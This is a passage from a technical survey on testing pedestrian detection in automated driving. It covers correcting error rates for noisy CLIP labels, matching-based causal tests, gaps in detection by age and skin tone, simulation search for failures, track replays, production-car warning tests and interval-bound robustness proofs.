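The correction is necessary because wrong labels make a weak slice look better than it is. Suppose 70% of the pedestrians labelled "dark clothing" really wear dark clothing, and 90% of those labelled "light clothing" really wear light clothing. The detector misses 20% of the first labelled group and 6% of the second. If h is the true miss rate for dark clothing and l the true miss rate for light clothing, then

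0.7h + 0.3l = 20%
0.1h + 0.9l = 6%

The solution is h = 27% and l = 3.7%. The true gap is 23 percentage points, while the labels show only 14. In general, with precisions p and q for the two labels and observed error rates x and y,

h = (x·q − y·(1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

which for these numbers is (0.20 × 0.9 − 0.06 × 0.3) / 0.6 = 27%.

This calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the labelling errors. This can fail, because a person in deep shadow is hard for both CLIP and the detector. Suppose CLIP recognises only 70% of the people in dark clothing, and the detector misses the unrecognised ones 20 percentage points more often than the others. The same observed rates then correspond to a true miss rate of 34% instead of 27%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found in their experiments that the two kinds of error are not always independent. They derive the additional terms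 for this case but leave them out in practice, because estimating them would take too much human checking.

The formula also becomes unstable when p + q is close to 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the two labelled groups contain the same mix of people, so the labels carry no information about the attribute. The program discards slices where the sum is too close to 1.

In a test on artificial tables with 200,000 rows and known weaknesses, the correction mattered little when more than 80% of the labels were right. With worse labels, a search on the observed rates found only the most obvious slices. The merged list recovered most of them, at the cost of a few false ones. On the celebrity portraits, the researchers could compare both rates with the true ones:

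| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

The observed rate was too low in all seven slices at the top of the merged list, by 16 points on average. The corrected rate was off by 10 points on average and too high in six of the seven. Ranking slices by corrected rate contributes to these overestimates, since slices with overestimated rates rise to the top. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider overestimating an error safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable for deciding where to look, but a safety case needs an error rate measured with reliable labels.

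### What the detector found in driving data

Gannamaneni and colleagues then applied the method to publicly available networks, including Faster R-CNN, which draws boxes around objects, and SETR, which assigns a class to each pixel. The table gives the largest and the worst of the top five slices for each of these two.

| Network and data | Slice | Share of pedestrians | Corrected error | Average error |
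|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Not blurry, partly hidden | 14.2% | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Not blurry | 34.4% | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | Adult, dark skin | 9.2% | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | Dark skin | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.5% |

All five BDD100K slices include "not blurry", which suggests that the detector misses sharp pedestrians more often than blurry ones. This is strange, and the labels are a likely explanation. Only 48% of the pedestrians that CLIP labelled "not blurry" were sharp, and 71% of those it labelled "blurry" were blurry. The formula therefore divides by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which greatly magnifies small differences.

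The published figures imply that the detector missed roughly 7% of the pedestrians labelled "not blurry" and 5% of those labelled "blurry". From this two-point gap, the correction produces an error rate of 12.6% for sharp pedestrians. Only 60 cut-outs were checked per label, so the precision of each label is uncertain by about 0.06. If both precisions were 0.06 higher, the corrected rate would be about 10%, and if both were 0.06 lower, it would be about 24%.

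The 22.1% figure for the worst slice depends on the same labels. The slice's other attribute, occlusion, comes from the dataset's own annotations, so the evidence that the detector does poorly on partly hidden people is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure. SMIRK's detector had a similar weakness with pedestrians at the edge of the image.

In a third experiment, on railway images, the correction failed. The network's average error was 64%, and the paper reports an error of 100% for the slice "young, dark skin". But it also puts this slice 46 points above the average, which implies a corrected error of 110%. The program evidently capped the result at 100%. CLIP's label "young" was right for only 42% of the people in these images.

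Excluding pedestrians who cover few pixels also limits the results. Gannamaneni and colleagues give three reasons: neither people nor CLIP can label such small images reliably, the pedestrians are probably far away and so less urgent, and size affects detection so strongly that it would hide the effects of every other attribute. The first and third reasons are sound. The second depends on speed, because a car travelling at 70 km/h on a slippery road must detect a pedestrian about 57 m away. A filter based on pixel area also removes more children than adults at the same distance, and it removes people who look small because a parked car hides most of them. Engineers need a separate test for these pedestrians that uses lidar to measure distance instead of estimating it from size.

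The search is also limited to missed pedestrians. A statue, a shadow or a poster can cause a false detection, so including false detections would require a list of attributes that describes almost everything on a street.

### Testing whether an attribute causes the failures

A high error rate in a slice does not show that the attribute defining the slice causes the errors. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 16% at night, regardless of their clothing. If half of the people in dark clothing appear at night but only a tenth of those in light clothing do, the miss rates are 9% for dark clothing and 3.4% for light. The difference comes from the time of day, so collecting more daytime images of people in dark clothing would not help.

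Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, address this problem by comparing similar cases. (DNNs are deep neural networks.) The counterfactual question is how well the network would have done if only the attribute under test had been different. Instead of creating a new image, they look for an existing case that comes close:

1. Take each pedestrian in the smaller of two groups.
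2. Find the pedestrian in the other group who is most similar in all other recorded attributes, such as distance and the share of the body that is visible.
3. Discard the pair if the two are not similar enough.
4. Average the difference in performance over the remaining pairs.

If the gap between the groups disappears, the attribute under test probably does not cause it. If the gap remains, the attribute becomes a more likely cause.

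They tried this on 24,424 pedestrians from the CARLA simulator, whose pedestrians all come from a fixed set of 3D figures. A segmentation network did worst on figures 9 and 23. The table compares its mean IoU on those two figures with its mean IoU on the four figures where it did best.

| Better figure | Gap to figure 9, all cases | Gap to figure 9, matched | Gap to figure 23, all cases | Gap to figure 23, matched |
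|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Matching removes most of the gap for figure 9. That figure evidently appeared in harder situations, so more training images of it would be unlikely to help. The gap for figure 23 grows slightly after matching, which suggests that the network has trouble with the figure itself.

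The pairs also help engineers narrow down the real cause. The network's mean IoU was 0.41 on the examples of figure 4 that matched an example of figure 9, but 0.60 on the rest. The matched examples therefore contain whatever makes the situation difficult, so engineers can search only those.

Matching can only account for attributes that someone recorded. Two pedestrians may match in distance and visibility even though one stands in front of a wall the same colour as her coat. The experiment also left out every pedestrian the network had missed completely, so its results concern how accurately the network outlined people, not how often it missed them. In a simulator, engineers can run a stricter test by replacing the pedestrian and keeping everything else in the scene the same, though Gannamaneni and colleagues consider that this takes too many resources for large numbers of cases.

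### Detection gaps by age, skin tone and light

The same difficulty affects studies of whether detectors detect some people less reliably than others. The largest gap reported so far is between children and adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets, which they had labeled by hand for gender and age. On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The average gap between men and women was 1.2 points, but at night the detectors missed women significantly more often than men.

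Children are shorter than adults, so they fill fewer pixels at the same distance. Li and colleagues included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, which reduces the difference in size without removing it. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) also accounts for the height of each pedestrian's bounding box when comparing miss rates. If children and adults of equal height in the image were missed equally often, better resolution might help more than additional pictures of children. Whatever the cause, a child would still be at greater risk than an adult at the same distance, so the requirement has to cover children separately.

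Findings on skin tone conflict. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites earlier research in which detectors missed people with darker skin more often. Li and colleagues found an average gap of only 0.4 points between skin tones, although an earlier version of their study was titled "Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street". The average was small, but three of the four general-purpose detectors had a significant gap. The gap may also depend on light, since it was 0.2 points by day and 3.2 points at night, but neither figure was statistically significant.

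The sample was too small to settle the question. If detectors miss about 30% of pedestrians at night, engineers would need around 3,700 people in each skin tone group to have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of three percentage points. Li and colleagues had 3,513 skin tone labels for day and night combined.

In Cityscapes, all five of the weakest slices found by the Systematic Weakness Detector included dark skin. But only 55% of the people CLIP labelled as dark-skinned in those images had dark skin. Li and colleagues did not label skin tone in CityPersons, a dataset made from Cityscapes images, because they found too few people with dark skin. CLIP may have assigned the label to people standing in shadow, in which case the slices would reflect poor light as well as skin tone. In BDD100K, where 82% of the "dark skin" labels were right, none of the five weakest slices included skin tone.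 The two experiments used different networks, so this difference does not prove that wrong labels caused the Cityscapes result, but that result needs to be checked with human labels before anyone relies on it.

The two studies also appear to disagree about age. One of the five weakest BDD100K slices is "adult, not blurry", with a corrected error of 14.7%, and none of the five includes children. But the blur labels make that figure unreliable, and the pixel filter may have removed many children, so this result is weak evidence against the large age gap that Li and colleagues measured with human labels.

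### Testing written hypotheses with newer vision-language models

A list of separate attributes cannot easily describe how objects relate to each other. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not express that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method from researchers at Apple, uses newer models to test whole sentences instead.

First, a large language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) proposes conditions in which the detector might fail, based on a description of the task. It proposes more after reading captions of a sample of the images. A vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL) then receives each object's position and a question about whether the object fits the hypothesis. From the values z that the model calculates for the words "yes" and "no", the method derives a score between 0 and 1:

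c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The method accepts a hypothesis as a weak slice if errors become more frequent as the score rises, so objects that fit the description well should cause more errors than those that fit it loosely. In one example, the method rejected the hypothesis that detectors fail on very distant cars because errors showed no consistent trend. Another hypothesis, about cars largely hidden by trees, had too few examples to accept or reject.

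To measure performance, three computer vision researchers defined 42 kinds of failure in about 12,000 images from everyday scenes, the KITTI driving dataset and a set of faces. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these kinds of failure. For the detection failures, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with HiBug2, a 2025 method that combines separate attributes. The figures show the share of top-ranked objects that belong to the correct slice.

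| Measure | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 objects | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Top 10 objects | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Top 20 objects | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Top 10, missed objects only | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Top 10, false detections only | 0.51 | 0.64 |

HiBug2 reached 0.77 in the top 5 when it also used Gemini, so part of the small difference there comes from the language model. In the top 10, HiBug2 stayed at 0.63 with either language model, so the gain there comes from the method. The largest improvement in the table is for false detections, which the Systematic Weakness Detector does not cover. A typical case is a rubbish container that looks like a truck, and a fixed list of attributes cannot easily express that resemblance.

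GH-ESD also gives engineers much less to read. It produced 102 slices, 74% of which matched a failure the experts had defined, while HiBug2 produced 3,666, with 36% matching. Gemini judged the matches and had also written the hypotheses, so its judgements may be biased towards its own wording.

The benchmark is easier than ordinary test data because Zhang and colleagues replaced every detection error outside the defined slices with the correct answer. Real results contain many isolated errors that can look like a pattern. Their standard check also uses the steepest rise in errors among many small groups of objects, and with so many groups, a steep rise can occur by chance. A version with a significance test and a correction for multiple testing performed about equally well and is the better choice for safety work.

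Unlike the Systematic Weakness Detector, GH-ESD does not estimate how often its labels are wrong, so it cannot correct a slice's error rate for labeling mistakes. People therefore need to label its slices before engineers measure their miss rates. Neither method can rank a condition missing from the recordings, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistics may not reveal failures that are rare in the test data.

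## Searching for failures in simulation and confirming them with real vehicles

Engineers can set a few parameters in a simulator to create an encounter that no recording contains, such as a pedestrian crouching in thick fog at sunset. They can then vary the parameters until the simulated car fails to stop, and check whether a real vehicle fails too.

### The search loop

A simulated scenario leaves some quantities open, such as the speed of the car, the speed of the pedestrian and the density of the fog. Each of these parameters has a permitted range. A search repeats four steps:

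1. Choose a value for every parameter.
2. Simulate the drive, with the perception component running on the simulated sensor data.
3. Score how close the run came to breaking the requirement, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next values.

The score matters because, while every run passes, a plain pass or fail result doesn't show which conditions are closer to failure. If the car stops 4 m from the pedestrian in light fog and 1 m away in thicker fog, the next run should use even thicker fog.

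Search methods differ mainly in step 4. Random sampling does not use the scores. Evolutionary search, which MLCSHE used to find the hazard boundary, recombines the most dangerous scenarios and makes small random changes. Bayesian optimisation uses the runs so far to fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the score of a new scenario almost instantly. The program can then check thousands of candidates with the surrogate and simulate only those with the worst or most uncertain predictions.

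Adaptive stress testing, a method from aircraft collision avoidance, selects a disturbance, such as sensor noise or a change in the pedestrian's pace, at each time step of the run. It favours likely disturbances that lead to a failure. It returns a sequence of events that ends in a crash, rather than a set of parameter values as the other methods do.

### Failures found in 1,000 runs

Bernhard (2024) compared several methods, though not adaptive stress testing, in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*. A YOLOv5 pedestrian detector, trained on images from the CARLA simulator, controlled the brakes of a simulated car. The eight scenarios were based on the pedestrian tests of the European safety rating programme Euro NCAP. Each had eight parameters, including rain, fog, the position of the sun, and the pedestrian's speed, appearance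 and way of moving. Each method had 1,000 runs per scenario, at about 30 seconds per run.

| Method | Failures in all eight scenarios | Scenarios with at least one failure | Failures in one left-turn scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Covering all pairs of values | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Evolutionary search | 298 | 8 | 91 |
| Surrogate: linear regression | 193 | 7 | 38 |
| Surrogate: Gaussian process | 234 | 8 | 38 |
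| Surrogate: neural network | 339 | 8 | 38 |

The methods that used earlier scores found 15 to 26 times as many failures as random sampling. Covering all pairs of values, the combinatorial method for checking test coverage, did no better than random sampling. The neural-network surrogate found the most failures in five scenarios and tied for first in a sixth. (The text of the thesis gives evolutionary search the lead in six scenarios, but its table does not.)

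Some of the failures in these totals are nearly the same. In the left-turn scenario, 80 of the 91 failures from evolutionary search had the sun at the same height, 0.47° above the horizon, and nearly all of them involved a slow pedestrian. Once the search had found one such failure, small changes to the other parameters produced dozens more. Compared with the Gaussian process, evolutionary search found 2.4 times as many failures in this scenario, but they covered only a third more of the possible pairs of parameter values. Evolutionary search can also be slow to find its first failures: with a pedestrian walking toward the car, it needed more than three times as many runs as random sampling to find two.

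The failures in the table may include runs without a collision. Bernhard divides the shortest time to collision by one plus the number of false detections, and counts a result of 0.1 s or less as a failure. A run whose shortest time to collision is 1 s therefore fails if the detector also reports nine false pedestrians. Even the random runs, with 13 failures in 8,000, do not give a failure rate for the road, because every fog density was equally likely in them, which is not true of real weather.

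### Rules that engineers can read

An engineer who receives 91 failing parameter settings still has to work out what they have in common. A decision tree can help by splitting the runs by one parameter at a time until most groups contain mainly failures or mainly passes. Each group then has a readable description, such as "fog above 80% and pedestrian slower than 4 km/h".

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, build such trees during the search instead of afterwards. Their method runs an evolutionary search for a while, fits a tree to the results, continues the search inside the tree's groups where most runs were dangerous, and fits a new tree. The additional runs make the tree's boundaries more accurate.

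The researchers tested an automatic emergency braking system with IEE, a supplier of automotive sensors. Four parameters described the road and weather, and five described the speed of the car and the position, direction and speed of a pedestrian. The road and weather values alone formed 11,242 combinations. At 1.2 minutes per simulation, running each combination once would take more than nine days, even with the speeds and positions fixed. Given the same search time, the method found 78% more distinct dangerous scenarios than an evolutionary search without trees. Three IEE engineers said in interviews that the descriptions were understandable and helped them debug the system and identify hardware changes, but the sample is small and possibly favourable because IEE was a partner in the work.

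In the search, a run counted as dangerous only if the system recognised the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and the car still hit the person at over 30 km/h. This criterion finds late or weak braking but excludes missed pedestrians. To find weaknesses in perception, engineers would have to replace it with one that counts late or missing detections.

A tree also concentrates the search where it has already found failures, so other regions may receive few tests. *DeepHyperion* (2021) instead tries to fill as many cells as possible in a map whose axes are features of the input or of the system's behaviour. For the same number of runs, this will probably find fewer failures than a tree-guided search but leave fewer regions untested.

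### Estimating the pass-fail boundary

A Gaussian process can estimate where passes turn into failures and how uncertain that estimate is. In an invented example, a car approaches a pedestrian in fog of density x, from 0 to 100%. The score is the distance left between the car and the pedestrian when the car stops. If the car hits the pedestrian, the score is negative and gives the extra distance the car would have needed to stop.

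Before any run, the model assumes an average score of 0 m with a standard deviation s of 6 m at every density. It also assumes that similar densities lead to similar scores, with the correlation

c(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2 · 20²))

Two densities 20 percentage points apart then have a correlation of 0.61, and two that are 40 points apart have 0.14. Let y be the list of observed scores, K the table of correlations between the tested densities, and c(x) the list of correlations between x and each tested density. The prediction at x is

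mean = c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y
standard deviation = s · √(1 − c(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ c(x))

Suppose the car stops 8 m short without fog and 5 m short in 40% fog, but would have needed another 4 m to stop in 80% fog. The left half of the table shows the predictions from these three runs, and the right half adds a fourth run.

| Fog | Mean ± standard deviation, 3 runs | Chance of collision | Mean ± standard deviation, 4 runs | Chance of collision |
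|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 ± 3.5 m | 2% | 5.9 ± 3.1 m | 3% |
| 60% | 0.1 ± 3.5 m | 49% | 3.0 m (measured) | 0% |
| 70% | −2.6 ± 2.5 m | 84% | −0.6 ± 0.8 m | 77% |
| 100% | −2.8 ± 4.8 m | 72% | −4.4 ± 4.3 m | 84% |

After three runs, the outcome is least certain near 60% density, so engineers simulate that next. The car stops 3 m short, and the estimated boundary moves from about 60% to between 68% and 70%. An evolutionary search would now concentrate on the collision at 80%. The Gaussian process also shows that the score at 100% is still uncertain by more than 4 m, because nobody has tested beyond 80%.

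The 3% chance of a collision at 20% fog depends on the assumed correlation. If scores were similar only within about 5 percentage points of fog instead of 20, the runs at 0% and 40% would provide almost no information about 20%, and the estimated chance would be 50%. Engineers usually estimate this distance from the runs, which works poorly if none of them has yet fallen in a narrow region of failures.

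Bernhard's left-turn scenario contains such a region. When the sun is below the horizon, street lamps provide enough light, and when it is more than about 1° above, daylight is sufficient. In between, a slow pedestrian stays in a dark corner of the image and the detector misses them. The Gaussian process smoothed over this narrow band and found only one failure in it. Most of the failures it found were in thick fog, which covers a wider range of parameter values. Engineers who want to map the boundary should therefore add some random or evolutionary runs in areas the Gaussian process predicts to be safe.

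Testers also cannot fill in a map by assuming that a car that stops in 60% fog will stop in 40% fog; they need to test the easier conditions too. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test implies passing easier ones. They tested eight open autopilots, and most were not rational in this sense.

Their second warning is about scenarios that no vehicle could handle, such as a pedestrian who steps out 10 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Engineers can remove these by rerunning the scenarios with a perfect detector, as in compositional falsification, and discarding those that still fail.

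### Scenarios proposed by language models

All these searches vary parameters someone has already chosen. A language model could suggest arrangements the engineers did not think of. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) presents a system that does this on a laptop, so a company does not have to send its designs to an outside service.

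One language model proposes a scenario in a structured text format, based on the requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings. A second model critiques the proposal against criteria for the field, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the scenario and returns measurements. If the result is an edge case, the tool generates similar scenarios. Otherwise, it generates a different kind. Finally, it groups the scenarios by their measurements and looks for common themes in the written descriptions, which may point to a triggering condition. The tool records each step, so engineers can trace a failure back to the requirement that prompted the test.

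Hodge and colleagues report that their method found more edge cases and hazards than baseline generators did. Their scenarios arrange obstacles, waypoints and goals for an autonomous system to navigate, which is a simpler task than recognising people in traffic. The structured format also limits what the models can express. A model may suggest a skateboarder, but the simulator can test this only if it has a figure that moves like one. A second model's approval is also no evidence that a scenario occurs on real roads.

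### Replaying simulated cases on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated test cases with a real car. They described the scenario in Scenic, a language in which a short program defines a set of scenes and how likely each one is. The toolkit VerifAI then chose scenes from that set, ran them in a simulator and checked each run against a formal requirement. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) lists other uses of VerifAI, including finding failures in an aircraft taxiing system and retraining it.

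In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and continues. The program left three parameters open: the pedestrian started after 7 to 15 s, walked 4 to 7 m, and hesitated for 1 to 3 s. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. VerifAI sampled 1,294 cases at random, and 2% broke this rule. The failures did not follow a simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests could have revealed.

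The researchers selected two cases that failed in simulation, three that passed but were close to failures, and two that passed and had only safe cases around them. They ran these seven cases at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, with a Lincoln sedan that used the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
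|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe, close to failures | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Safe, far from failures | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The simulator was a good guide to which cases were worth testing. Five of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and one ended with the car hitting the dummy. According to the simulator, picking cases at random would have produced about one failure in 50 runs. Preparing the track took about eight people half a day, and some 25 runs took another half-day, so choosing cases well saves a lot of work.

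The table is much weaker evidence that a case is safe. Even with no failures in five runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe runs is 45%. One case passed in simulation with a minimum distance of 5.85 m, but on the track the minimum distance was 1.94 m.

Only one of the six unsafe track runs was caused by perception. In that run, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, which led to the collision. Fremont and colleagues attributed four others to the planner, which alternated between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. The experiment therefore supports using simulation to find unsafe driving in general, but it provides very little evidence on whether a detector that misses a simulated pedestrian will also miss a real one in the same conditions.

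### Why simulators and roads give different verdicts

Fremont and colleagues measured the gap more directly by simulating four recorded track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual timing. They compared the paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two drives in position or timing. The simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 m or seconds. The repeated simulations differed from one another by 1 to 4, despite identical settings, because the driving software did not respond identically each time.

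Part of this gap came from physical differences. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator modeled a slight slope incorrectly, and engineers started the dummy by hand with a countdown timer. Other differences affect perception directly. The simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one, and rendered images can differ from camera images in ways that change a network's output. These differences remained even though the simulator contained a detailed copy of the test site, built from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs. Bernhard avoided the problem by training and testing the detector only on simulated images, so the failures in that comparison may not occur with a real camera.

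Two simulators can also give different verdicts on the same scenario. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) saves time by predicting when a simple simulator will give the same verdict as a detailed one. The detailed simulator renders sensor data and calculates the forces on the car, while the simple one gives the driving software the true positions of all objects and uses a basic model of motion. In the experiments, the simple one was 1.8 to 4 times as fast. Before the search, SimFusion runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict from the scenario parameters whether the verdicts will match. During the search, it runs a scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier predicts a match with high confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise.

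With the same time budget, a search that used a classifier to choose between the faster and the detailed simulator found more failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. It found on average 2.1 times as many as a search using only the detailed simulator, and 1.6 times as many as a search with a surrogate. Choosing at random did not produce the same gains, so they come from the classifier and not simply from having a faster simulator.

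The two kinds of disagreement between the simulators have different meanings for perception. The simple simulator does not run the detector, so it cannot reproduce a missed pedestrian. If a scenario is safe in the simple simulator but ends in a collision in the detailed one, the cause may be a missed detection or more realistic braking, and engineers should examine it. If the classifier wrongly predicts that the simulators agree, the search can overlook a perception failure. Sorokin and colleagues therefore send doubtful cases to the detailed simulator. The failures they confirmed are still simulated. One of the two driving systems they tested only plans paths, so the gain could be different for finding missed detections.

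Some newer simulators rebuild a street from the camera and lidar recordings of a real drive. Others generate video with a world model, a network trained to predict how a driving scene will continue. Both can produce more lifelike images, but Bernhard notes that a perception network may respond differently to two images that look alike to a person. Engineers can check for this by recreating a recorded drive and comparing which pedestrians the detector misses in the recording and in the simulation. They need to repeat this in each condition that matters, because a world model trained on few foggy drives may be least reliable in fog.

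### Noise limits for different driving situations

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by altering real recordings instead of rendering new scenes. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA did this with Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter vision-language-action model that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what it will do, and outputs a path for the car. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded clips, then repeated each clip once with each of eight alterations: four levels of random pixel noise, two levels of fog, a darker image and a brighter image.

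The noise limit for a situation is the highest tested level (10, 30, 50 or 70) at which the path's average error stays within 15% of its value on the unaltered clips. To measure severity, the researchers took the runs in which the alteration changed the model's explanation and sorted them into six groups by how far the path had moved. The last column gives the share of these runs in the two worst groups.

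| Situation | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval for the limit | Severe changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |
| Responding to a stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |

At stop signals, the model tolerated more noise than when keeping its lane, but once the explanation had changed, its path was about four times as likely to change severely. A single noise limit for the whole operational design domain would hide this difference. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose stating both a limit and a severity for each situation, which is a sensible extension of testing by cell.

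The difference in limits is less certain than the difference in severity, because the intervals overlap widely and the limit for stop signals reached 70 in only 56% of repeated samples. For all classified clips together, the limit was 50 because the error at noise level 70 was 2.214 m, 5 mm above the permitted 2.209 m. A percentage margin also allows more error where the model is already less accurate. The average error on unaltered clips was 1.31 m for lane keeping and 2.47 m at stop signals, so the 15% margin is 0.20 m for lane keeping and 0.37 m at stop signals.

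The severity measure combines the deviation over 64 points of the path but does not show whether the car would have hit anything. Because the clips are recordings, an early error cannot grow or correct itself as it would in a simulator or on a track.

### Pedestrian warnings in production cars

In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu reports track tests of production cars. In 2020, under NHTSA supervision, testers drove eleven vehicles of that model year, from ten manufacturers, at 40 km/h toward an adult mannequin. The mannequin crossed from either side, stood in the lane facing away, or walked away from the car. The tests took place in daylight and at night without street lighting, with either low or high beams. Since the testers could not access the detectors, they recorded whether the car warned the driver.

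Adding up the results for all eleven vehicles gives the following totals:

| Light | Tests | No warning | Share without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| Night, high beam | 191 | 32 | 17% |
| Night, low beam | 152 | 50 | 33% |

Hsu describes the high-beam results as similar to those in daylight, but the share of tests without a warning was twice as high with high beams. The vehicles also differed so much that an average over all eleven would describe hardly any of them. Two vehicles gave a warning in 36 of 37 daytime tests and in none of 22 tests with low beams. Two others gave a warning in every test in all three kinds of light. One vehicle never gave a warning for a crossing mannequin, even by day, but did so in 15 of 19 tests with a mannequin that stood still or walked away.

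The warnings also came later with low beams. For a mannequin crossing from the near side, the average time to collision at the warning was 1.26 s by day and 0.86 s with low beams, excluding tests without a warning. Hsu treats larger values as slower detection, but if they are times to collision, as the paper describes them, larger values mean earlier warnings. At 40 km/h, a car travels less than 10 m in 0.86 s, but it needs about 13 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay.

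These small samples are much better at confirming a weakness than at ruling one out. If a car gives no warning in 11 tests, the 95% lower bound on its miss rate is 76%, so this region is known weak under almost any requirement. Another car gave a warning in all 20 tests with low beams, but its miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Both figures apply only to one adult mannequin on a clear track. They also describe the whole warning system, so the software that decides when to warn the driver could be responsible for a missing warning, rather than the detector.

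Hsu also reviewed eight public pedestrian datasets. Three included night images, but none recorded whether the headlights were on low or high beam. Engineers who searched those datasets for subsets where perception performs poorly would have had to add the labels themselves to separate the two conditions.

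## What mathematical proof can establish about a perception network

A proof covers every input in a defined set, not just those that have been tested. For a perception network, the set usually consists of one camera image and all slightly altered versions of it.

### The local robustness theorem

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual statement for a network f that assigns an image x to a class. For a chosen distance ε,

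for every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x)

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. The distance is often the largest change in any single pixel value. If ε is one grey level out of 255, the theorem covers every image in which each value is at most one level higher or lower. Even this narrow set contains far too many images to test one by one.

The theorem guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the set. That answer is correct for the whole set if it is correct for x, which somebody has to check against a label. If the network misses a pedestrian in x and the theorem holds, it also misses her in every variant.

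### Interval bounds through two units

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take an invented network with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two such units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network reports a pedestrian when y is positive, and here y = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range and calculates the lowest and highest possible result of every step.

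| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| h₁ | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.76 to 1.24 |
| h₂ | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.44 |
| y, interval bounds | 0.30 to 0.90 | −0.12 to 1.24 |
| y, true range | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.12 to 1.04 |

At ε = 0.05, the lower bound on y is positive, which proves that the network reports a pedestrian for every permitted pair of pixel values. At ε = 0.12, y is still positive for every permitted pair, but the proof fails. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires the first pixel to be dark, with the highest h₂, which requires the same pixel to be bright, and no image can meet both conditions.

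Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and adds impossible combinations of its own. In the first column, the calculated range of y is 1.5 times as wide as the true one. If ten layers each widened the range by that factor, the final range would be about 58 times too wide. However, the method is fast. Finding the bounds takes only two passes through the network, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022).

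### Complete verifiers and branch-and-bound

Interval propagation is an incomplete method, so a failed proof leaves the question open. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. This can take a very long time, because finding the exact distance to the nearest change of class is NP-complete, as *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes. As a result, no known method is fast for every large network.

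Branch-and-bound combines the two approaches by splitting a case whenever the bounds are too loose. In the example with ε = 0.12, the second unit may be on or off, so the verifier treats the two possibilities separately:

- If it is on, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, and y simplifies to 3x₂ − x₁, which is at least 0.12.
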